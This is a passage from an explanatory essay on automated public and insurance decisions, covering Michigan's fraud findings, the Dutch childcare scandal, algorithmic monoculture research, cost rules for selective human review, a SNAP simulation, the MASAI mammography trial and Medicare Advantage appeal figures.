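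The forms made it harder for claimants to defend themselves. CSG had told Michigan's unemployment agency to explain to claimants what it suspected and how much money was at stake, and to make clear that they had to answer. The agency's new questionnaire left out the facts behind the allegation, which the old one had included, and didn't mention that failing to respond would count as fraud. Patti Jo Cahoo, who said she never saw her questionnaire, received a bill for $34,475, made up of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty for the rest. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

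Every one of these systems allowed appeals, but low appeal rates and slow hearings limited how much they could make up for the missing human checks. In Michigan, only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, were resolved on appeal, and nobody appealed the other 62,784. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Even at these low rates, hearings couldn't keep up, because a program can issue findings overnight while a judge has to hear each appeal separately. Michigan's backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

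In December 2014 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, and the hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while the dispute was still open. That September the agency read what he had sent, declared its findings "null and void", and later returned his money. Michigan had a similar problem after it switched off automatic fraud findings. The agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a $55 million fund for workers whom the agency had ordered to repay benefits before it dealt with their protests or appeals.

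Even a long run of successful appeals may not get a rule changed. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, yet the Robodebt scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In Michigan, judges reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back 92% of the fraud findings they reviewed. Until its own review showed that the automatic findings nobody had appealed were nearly as bad, the agency could have assumed that only the weakest findings reached a judge.

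### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring program to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials assessed the claims, but thousands of parents were still harmed. From 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the childcare costs, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It also regarded dual nationality as suspicious. The authority stopped parents' allowances without giving a reason and demanded back thousands of euros that many of them didn't have.

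A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the scandal found that an administrative error "without malicious intent" could be enough to start a fraud investigation, according to the Associated Press. Michigan's program had made much the same mistake about intent, but in this case officials made it too. The courts did not correct it either. DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the committee held ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges partly responsible.

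Automation bias may explain some of this, since a risk score can make an ordinary mistake look like fraud. But an official who faithfully applied such a harsh policy would have harmed honest parents even without a score. The Dutch case shows that officials, and even judges, don't protect people when they all apply or uphold the same bad rule. It doesn't prove that the officials were useless, because nobody knows how many more parents would have suffered without them.

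The compensation scheme has since made errors in parents' favour. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the Ministry of Finance had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the report, which relies on seven unnamed sources and internal emails and memos. Each parent received €30,000 or more, so the total would be at least €600 million. As with other wrongful grants, appeals could not have revealed these errors.

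## Is it riskier when one system replaces many human judges?

Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS each repeated one mistake across thousands of cases, whereas human officials would probably have made a variety of mistakes. Whether that makes a single system riskier depends on what happens when many errors occur together instead of one at a time.

### The same average, a different spread

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. It will average 1,000 mistakes a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly total typically is from that average, is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. The total will therefore be between 900 and 1,100 in almost every year.

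Now suppose the agency's program is perfect except for one fault, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and makes all of that year's decisions wrong. The average is still 1,000 mistakes a year, but the standard deviation is 100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 9,950. On average, the program makes no mistakes in 99 years out of 100 and gets all 100,000 decisions wrong in the remaining year.

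Most offices fall somewhere in between. If the errors in any two cases have a correlation of r, the standard deviation for n decisions with error rate p is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)).

If each of 100,000 decisions has a 1% chance of being wrong, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 31 when errors are independent and about 9,950 when they are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two errors, it is about 995, more than 30 times the figure for independent errors. Officials who share a manual and a supervisor also make correlated errors, so their standard deviation is above 31 even before an agency replaces them with software.

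In both examples, each claimant has a 1% chance of a wrong decision. If each mistake does the same harm regardless of how many others there are, the expected harm is also the same, and only the average number of mistakes matters.

Whether mistakes are scattered or happen together matters when harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. Suppose everyone with a wrong decision appeals, and the appeals office can correct 2,000 decisions a year. It can handle 1,000 scattered mistakes within a year. After a fault that affects all 100,000 people, 98,000 would be waiting at the end of the first year, and the last would wait 50 years. A family that loses a payment can sometimes borrow from relatives, but not if the relatives have lost theirs as well.

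On the other hand, a shared fault is easier to notice and needs only one repair. If the agency found the fault within a week and reversed the decisions, the fault would have briefly harmed about 1,900 people, whereas nobody may ever find 1,000 scattered mistakes. But this advantage depends on someone checking for faults, and Michigan took 22 months to turn off its automatic fraud findings.

### When every firm uses the same ranking

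Errors can also coincide when several organisations judge the same person using the same system or closely similar ones. Critics call it algorithmic monoculture when all decisions of a kind are made this way. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field has the same plant.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared system can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In its model, each of two firms ranks candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire one candidate each, in random order, taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

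For example, suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm, and small ranking mistakes are more likely than large ones. The following results come from one such case:

| | Each firm uses its own recruiter | Both firms use the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a list puts the best candidate first | 57.1% | 59.8% |
| Chance that neither firm hires the best candidate | 11.6% | 12.7% |
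| Average total value of the two hires | 4.48 | 4.47 |

If two firms use the same hiring algorithm and it underrates the best candidate, both firms do too. With separate recruiters, the second firm may notice what the first one missed. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if both had used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

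The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. The theorem shows that a more accurate system can make decisions worse overall, but not that it usually does.

### Exclusion across a whole sector

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, are more concerned about the people whom every firm turns away. They first argue that a single arbitrary decision in hiring or lending usually doesn't wrong anyone. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. They make exceptions for discrimination, broken promises and areas such as criminal justice, where people are owed accuracy.

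An arbitrary hiring rule, such as one based on purple shoelaces, is a bigger problem when most employers use it, because rejected applicants have few other places to apply. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from most of the jobs or loans in a sector requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even if the rule makes money for the firms, that may not be enough to justify it. They report that over a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same screening product, HireVue.

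They recommend breaking up such monopolies, but doubt that this would be enough if competitors train their systems on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how shared data can lead competing systems to make the same mistake. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual career history, and several vendors train their models on the same 1,000 records. The records have a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every model may reject its members. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. If the group is missing, training more models on the same records won't help, so applying to five firms may give an applicant no better chance than applying to one.

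*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether automated systems that share components fail the same individuals more often. Sharing training data reliably increased these common failures. The results for sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

### How often do separate systems fail the same person?

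Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, explain why average error rates don't show whether different systems reject the same people. Suppose three companies each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two get no job at any of the companies. If each company rejects a different pair, all ten candidates still have a chance somewhere. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

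The researchers then looked at commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using an audit that covered 2020 to 2022. The systems recognised spoken commands, judged the emotion in a face or decided whether a text was positive. On each of eleven datasets, the researchers compared how often all three available systems were wrong with how often this would happen if they erred independently. It happened more often than that on all eleven. Three examples show how large the gap can be:

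| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

When companies improved their systems, they mostly fixed errors on cases that the other systems already got right. Cases that every system had failed made up 27% of the errors a company could have fixed, but only 10% of the errors it fixed. When Amazon improved its text system, it corrected 78 of these shared failures and created 78 new ones.

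Toups and colleagues think the systems fail together partly because some inputs are harder. They don't think this is the full explanation, since the systems also failed together on some faces that human labellers found easy. These are old systems doing fairly low-stakes tasks, so we can infer little from the numbers about today's hiring or credit models. But the tendency to fail together seems to have persisted, since Kim and colleagues also found it in large language models.

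Monoculture is worse than human judgement only if people's errors are more varied. Toups and colleagues also compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images, and the dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did. However, the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' agreement didn't vary significantly with skin tone. Two doctors are a very small sample, but the result gives reason not to assume that people's errors are more varied than software's.

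### The reply to the critics

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is much less harmful than its critics think. (Raghavan also wrote the 2021 paper with Kleinberg.) They compare an extreme case, in which every firm hires entirely by one algorithm, with "polyculture", in which each firm has its own.

Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. Ten candidates will be left without a job, whatever algorithms the firms use. Even if the firms share a ranking, a candidate rejected by one can be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top candidate at the next. So a shared algorithm can shut a particular applicant out of work, but if the firms used different algorithms, another applicant would be out of work instead.

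Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture can raise, lower or not change the risk that one race or sex is overrepresented among the ten who miss out, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. Using 90 different algorithms doesn't necessarily protect a group, even if they are not all biased against it, because people can miss out without coming last on anyone's list. Someone whom every firm ranks second might never get an offer. A shared algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine.

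Another version of the objection is that someone ranked 95th by a fixed, shared algorithm may have no chance of a job, whereas many different algorithms might give them some chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness. They also doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates a chance when others have stronger claims.

Monoculture might leave the same people jobless year after year if the algorithm looked only at things people can't change, but a decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Polyculture can also leave out the same person repeatedly. If two firms are each hiring one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, they hire A and C. If both firms then reverse their rankings, they still hire A and C, and B is left out again.

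They find arguments about people's control over their own prospects inconclusive. A single algorithm gives everyone one target to game, but a polyculture favours people who can apply more often. Kim and colleagues' simulated job market supports the second point. Applicants who applied to 30 firms instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job if the firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if the firms shared a language model. With the shared model, applicants who got jobs were also more likely to get an employer they preferred, because the firms favoured the same candidates, who could then choose between offers.

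### The argument from information

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that many separate judgements contain more information than one. In their simulation, each firm estimated the quality of 1,000 candidates with random error. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate of the same accuracy.

A related objection, which they think may be the strongest, is that a single system can stop learning about people it has misjudged. If the first few recruiters on a shared platform happen to scroll past a good candidate, the platform may stop showing her to anyone. Separate systems would each assess her without relying on the others' data. They prove that in a simple version of this problem, where people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, separate groups eventually identify the better option more reliably than one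 group that shares information.

They answer both objections by combining the separate systems into one. When the simulated firms shared the average of everyone's estimates, they hired slightly better people than firms with separate estimates. In a longer simulation where firms also learned from whom they hired, firms that combined their estimates made clearly better hires overall and identified the best candidates about as well. They add that real people and algorithms make correlated errors, so separate estimates would contain less extra information than the simulations assume.

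This answer works in principle, but Hedden and Raghavan admit it may be impractical. Combining the judgements of every hiring manager would mean asking all of them about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of using an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan rely partly on competition instead. If a shared system overlooks good people, a firm can profit by finding them. They report that in models where firms choose freely between shared and separate rankings, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one firms reach, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. A welfare agency, however, has no competitor who could profit from finding the claimants it wrongly refuses.

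### Benefits, credit and fraud findings

The argument that monoculture can't leave more people out depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, more people would be hired under polyculture. They dismiss this for hiring because it would mean polyculture somehow creates jobs. But most benefits work this way. Everyone who meets the legal conditions qualifies, and one family's payment doesn't use up another's.

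Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and any decision-maker, human or machine, wrongly refuses 2% of them. On the first decision, 200 people lose out whether one program decides every claim or many officials share the work. The difference appears if they all try again:

| Who decides the second time | Still wrongly refused |
| --- | --- |
| The same program, with the same facts | 200 |
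| Another decision-maker, error correlation of 0.5 | 102 |
| Another decision-maker, independent errors | 4 |

Here monoculture does exclude more people, and nobody else gains a payment as a result. Creel and Hellman's argument also becomes simpler. A public agency has a duty to apply the law correctly, so even one arbitrary refusal wrongs the claimant, whether or not other agencies would also refuse.

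Credit is harder to classify. Hedden and Raghavan treat the amount of credit as roughly fixed, since lenders have a certain amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. That seems reasonable for one bank in one month, but over a longer period a bank that finds more good borrowers can probably raise more money. If lenders approve everyone above a threshold, variety among lenders helps bad borrowers too. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers and wrongly accept 10% of bad ones. If their errors are identical, 10% of good borrowers can't get a loan and 10% of bad borrowers can. If their errors are independent, almost all good borrowers can get a loan, but so can about 41% of bad borrowers.

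Using different systems to detect fraud can hurt innocent people, because a single false accusation can ruin someone, whereas a job applicant needs only one firm to say yes. Suppose five agencies each screen the same people and each wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. If all five use the same system, 2% of honest people are flagged, each by all five agencies. If the agencies' errors are independent, 9.6% are flagged at least once, but almost nobody is flagged by all five. The average number of false accusations is the same, so the better arrangement depends on whether the first accusation or the fifth causes most of the harm. The shared system is far more dangerous for someone who could survive losing one agency's payments but not all five.

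Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, so their conclusion shouldn't be stretched to cover diagnosis or bail.

### Consistency and second chances

A single system has the advantage of consistency. With human judges, a defendant's liberty can depend on whether a lenient or a strict judge hears the case, which is hard to justify. But a consistent system also repeats its errors, so if a program wrongly refuses one self-employed claimant, it will wrongly refuse the next one with the same records.

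Because officials judge differently, a person refused by one may be approved by another, but these second chances are haphazard. They go to people who know they can try again and have the time to do it, and the second official may be harsher than the first. An agency can provide second chances without inconsistent first decisions by applying one rule to everyone and guaranteeing that a different decision-maker, with different information, will reconsider any refusal.

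For hiring and lending, Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random between equally accurate models. Two models may each find nine of the ten best applicants but miss a different one. An employer that picks one of the two at random for each decision loses no accuracy, and neither of the missed applicants is shut out every time. This makes sense where there aren't enough places for everyone who deserves one. It would be a poor way to decide benefits, because everyone who meets the conditions should receive them.

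Picking a model at random helps only if the models miss different people. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) warn that developers often choose popular methods out of habit or convenience, which makes their models alike.

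## How much human review is worth paying for?

If an agency guarantees that a different person will reconsider every refusal, it has to pay for every review, including the many that change nothing. The alternative is selective review, in which a person reviews only cases chosen for their uncertainty or stakes, or at random.

### A rule for choosing cases

A case is worth sending to a person when the expected harm that the review averts is greater than the expected harm from wrongful overrides plus the cost of the review. Let p be the chance that the machine's decision in this case is wrong, H the harm a wrong decision does, and c the cost of a review. As in the earlier formula for errors after review, d is the catch rate and f the wrongful override rate. Review pays if

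pdH > (1 − p)fH + c,

which is the same as

p > (f + c/H)/(d + f).

Suppose a wrong decision of either kind does $2,000 of harm, a review costs $40, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct decisions. Review is worth paying for when the chance of error exceeds 0.04/0.62, or about 6.5%. If a decision has a 10% chance of being wrong, reviewing it averts $120 of expected harm and costs $40 in reviewer time plus $36 in expected harm from wrongful overrides. If the chance is 3%, the review averts only $36 and costs about $79.

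The threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Review pays above an error probability of |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% |
| A wrong decision does $200 of harm | 35% |
| A wrong decision does $20,000 of harm | 3.5% |
| A review costs $10 | 4.0% |
| The reviewer catches only 30% of errors | 12.5% |
| The reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of correct decisions | 10.8% |

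The threshold never falls below 3.2%, however high the stakes, because at that point this reviewer adds as many errors as they correct. An agency that wants to protect people from very harmful errors may therefore need a more accurate reviewer before it adds more reviews. If a wrong decision does less than about $67 of harm, a $40 review isn't worth paying for even when the decision is certainly wrong, because the reviewer would correct it only 60% of the time.

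To see how much it matters which cases people review, suppose the imaginary welfare agency can sort 10,000 decisions into three groups by their chance of being wrong.

| Chance of error | Decisions | Harm averted by review | Harm from wrongful overrides | Cost of review | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8,000 | $96,000 | $316,800 | $320,000 | −$540,800 |
| 5% | 1,500 | $90,000 | $57,000 | $60,000 | −$27,000 |
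| 20% | 500 | $120,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 | +$84,000 |

The agency loses about $484,000 if it reviews every decision. It gains $84,000 if it reviews only the riskiest 500, but leaves 155 errors in the other two groups uncorrected.

Wrongful denials and wrongful grants rarely do equal harm. If a wrongful denial does $10,000 of harm and a wrongful grant does $2,000, reviewing a denial is worth the cost when the probability of error is above about 1.3%. Someone has to choose the harm figures, and that choice can determine whether a whole group of claimants gets a human reviewer.

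Lonkar proves a similar rule for software that reads financial documents, and adds a limit on how many cases the reviewers can handle. An agency that reaches this limit should start with the cases where a review is expected to do the most good per hour. If all cases have equal stakes and take equally long to review, those are the cases where the automated decision is most likely to be wrong.

### Confident mistakes

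The rule works only if the agency can estimate p for each case. The estimates have to be calibrated, which means that among decisions with an estimated 10% chance of error, about 10% are wrong. Suppose a program estimates a 2% chance of error for decisions about self-employed claimants when the true figure is 15%. The agency will review none of these decisions, although each review would have been worth $106 on average after costs.

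An average can hide this problem, because a program can be well calibrated for claimants overall but badly calibrated for a small group. Lonkar also warns that the estimate has to apply to the whole decision. If a benefit decision depends on ten facts, and the program has an independent 99% chance of reading each one correctly, it will get at least one wrong in about 9.6% of cases. An agency that relied on the 1% error rate for each fact would skip reviews it ought to pay for.

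Some mistakes will never reach a reviewer under this rule. A program that treats an unanswered letter as proof of fraud, as Michigan's did, could estimate a very low chance of error for each finding. To find such errors, the agency has to review a random sample of the decisions it would otherwise leave alone. Most of these reviews will individually cost more than they save, but they can show that the estimates are wrong.

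The sample may need to be large. Lonkar gives a formula for how many independent cases an agency must check, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given limit. The agency must check 299 cases for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If many of the claims come from one employer's payroll file, they aren't independent, and the agency will need to check more.

The assessors also have to be more accurate than the ordinary reviewer in the example. In a sample of 1,000 decisions with 10 errors, that reviewer would correct 6 and wrongly change about 20, so the agency would count about 26 errors instead of 10. If three independent assessors reviewed each case, as in the Los Angeles court study, a sample of 299 would cost about $36,000 at $40 an assessment.

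### Programs that learn when to defer

A program can be unsure about a case that people find even harder. Suppose it gets 30% of claims from self-employed people wrong, and 30% of claims with illegible handwriting. Officials get only 10% of the self-employed claims wrong, because they can phone and ask, but 40% of the illegible ones. With 100 claims of each kind, the program makes 60 errors by itself. If the agency sends all 200 uncertain claims to officials, they make 50 errors. If it sends them only the self-employed claims, the total falls to 40.

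In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a way to train programs to make this distinction, which they called learning to defer. The program learns from past cases and people's decisions in them, then either decides each new case or passes it to a person. Because it learns both tasks together, its training can favor accuracy on the cases it will keep. In tests with simulated decision-makers, the method could make the combined decisions of program and person more accurate and less biased.

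*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar et al., 2023) later found that existing training methods could fail to find a good division of cases even when a simple one with no errors existed. It also proved that finding a good division is computationally hard in general, even for simple models, and proposed a training method that avoids some of these failures.

A more basic difficulty is that an agency would need past cases with both an official's decision and the right answer, and many agencies have no record of the right answer. The program would also learn the strengths of the particular officials who handled those cases. If they leave, or tire of seeing only difficult files, it may send cases to people who don't decide them better than it would.

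### A simulation of food-assistance errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. A state's payment error rate is its overpayments plus its underpayments, as a percentage of benefits issued. Under a federal law passed in 2025, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the benefits themselves from October 2027, which can come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

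Having an experienced official check cases before the money goes out can lower the payment error rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways of choosing what to check. In ordinary review, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and officials search chosen parts of the riskiest files, such as earned income. In AI-targeted review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In combined review, officials check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged files.

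The simulation applied invented AI flags and corrections to state auditors' reviews of real households from 2024. Its main assumptions were:

| | Searching part of a file | Checking an AI flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Errors within reach | Any in that part of the file | Only those visible in the file, of which the AI flags 80% |
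| False leads | The part may contain no error | 20% of flags are false |

Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below the limit, ordinary review 25 and AI-targeted review 19. Where both ordinary and combined review succeeded, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much. Review based on AI flags alone worked well in California, but in Massachusetts it reached a point where it found no more errors. The simulated AI couldn't detect income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it.

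Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. An hour of checking flags corrects about 7.7 errors, while an hour of searching corrects 0.6 if one in five of the searched parts contains an error. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, combined review remained cheaper in most places, but the gap changed a good deal. Ordinary review typically cost 14 times as much as combined review when a search took 20 minutes instead of 10, and 3.5 times as much when a search took 5 minutes. It cost 2.8 times as much when officials corrected 80% of errors in a search instead of 50%.

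The real gap could be smaller still. In a state case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in less than five minutes, or under 2.5 minutes for each type of income. The simulation did not include searches that fast, though faster searches may miss more.

The simulated officials never overturn a correct decision either. If they wrongly overrode 2% of correct decisions, ordinary review would probably do more harm than flag checks, because it involves many more files without errors. But officials might also believe some false flags, and if they accepted a quarter of them, each hour of flag checks would add 0.6 errors. The costs also leave out the price of building the AI, and nobody has yet shown that a real one would find 80% of the visible errors.

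The simulation measures the errors that a state would have to pay for. Its records cover households that received benefits, so they don't include anyone the state wrongly refused. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that extra checks could delay payments or lead officials to demand more documents from applicants. If those demands cause eligible families to give up, the state's error rate could fall while more people go without food assistance.

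### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

Breast screening offers better evidence, because researchers have tested selective review on real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*.

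*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and detection results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which compare AI-supported screening with standard double reading and include interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

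| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

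With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise by 20% or more, and the results make that unlikely. They don't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the difference could be chance, with a plausible range from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the women screened this way had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have made the woman ill. Two years of follow-up can't show how many cancers were of each kind.

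A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in the trial, so it supports replacing some second readers but not all readers. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing which mammograms needed two readers and how much came from the highlighted areas. An agency that copied only the selection might lose some of the improvement.

The AI can make confident mistakes here too. In the comparison of AI versions, the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that screening detected, but to only 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's procedure, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for more than half of those interval cancers. Some of these cancers were probably invisible at the time. To find out how many were visible, a screening programme could send a random share of low-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist.

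### Appeals as a cheaper check

An agency can avoid choosing cases at all by letting affected people do it. It then pays for a review only when someone objects.

Some of the best figures on this come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before covering it. The figures show how many denials are ever reconsidered, though they don't distinguish automated denials from those made by people.

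According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a report from the health research organisation KFF, insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 115 were appealed and 93 of those were reversed, while the other 885 received no further review.

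KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses the figures that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers have since published for 2025. These insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The figures cover fewer insurers than those for 2024, so they don't show a trend. The new rules don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals.

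### Why reversals don't measure errors

In the 2024 figures, about four in five appealed denials were reversed, but the share of all denials that were wrong may be different, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. That share could be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was right, to almost 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

A random sample can narrow this down. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG, 2022) had experts examine 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, along with 250 refusals to pay for care already given. It found that 13% of the prior authorisation denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurer should probably have approved them. That same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. Among the refusals to pay, 18% met the rules, and the inspector general attributed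 most of these to human error during manual review.

KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, so a reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. The appeals process also affects the result. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully. Medicaid plans and plans sold under the Affordable Care Act don't have this automatic review, and in 2025 the large insurers reversed only 47% of appealed denials in the former and 43% in the latter.

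Reversal rates also vary by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. According to the trade site DistilINFO, insurers denied 12% of these requests, and patients appealed 18% of the denials. Insurers reversed 95% of the denials they reconsidered. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's concern about the denials that nobody appealed.

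KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post acute care at substantially higher rates* gives denial rates of 65% for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation, two more expensive kinds of care. The hospital association AHA reports that insurers reversed 36% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively. An agency that used reversal rates to find its worst decisions would look at nursing facilities first. But these figures can't show whether nursing facility denials were worse or whether only people with very strong cases appealed them.

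Even so, appeals can be good value for an agency. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, the rate in the inspector general's sample. The reviewer from earlier, at $40 a case, would cost $40,000, correct 78 of the wrong denials and add about 17 wrongful grants. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials, so an agency with the same appeal rate would hear about 75 cases and reverse about 60. If all 60 reversals were justified and a hearing cost $200, the agency would spend $15,000 and add no errors.

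That comparison makes appeals look better than they are, because it counts a reversal as a full correction even if the patient waited months for it, and it leaves out the time and money people spend appealing. Relying on appeals also leaves 70 people with a wrong denial and no review. Because the 13% error rate is well above the 6.5% threshold, the agency could justify reviewing every denial before it takes effect and keeping appeals for the mistakes that remain.

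### Who appeals

Appeals can replace review only if the people who receive wrong decisions are the ones who appeal. There is little direct evidence about who appeals. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) reports that many patients don't know they can.

It also describes the case of Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare bile duct cancer. Her insurer paid for months of tests to see whether she could have a liver transplant, then refused several times to cover the operation. She and her husband thought they had run out of options. Although her case was exceptionally serious, she won approval only after getting help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters. She received her new liver in May 2026.

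Figures from traditional Medicare, the version run directly by the government, suggest that the people who appeal are not always those with the best cases. KFF gives these results for 2022:

| Type of request | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
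| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

Equipment denials had by far the lowest appeal rate and the highest success rate on appeal. This may be because an ambulance company with many similar denials has staff who know the appeals procedure, while someone refused a wheelchair has to learn it for one case. Or perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed over equipment. Either way, the number of appeals would be a poor guide to where the mistakes are.

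Appeal rates also differ between insurers, ranging in 2024 from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. An agency could partly correct for this by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appeals. It could also make appealing easier, for example by letting people object with a single reply to the denial letter. More people would then appeal, and the reversal rate might fall even if the decisions were no better.

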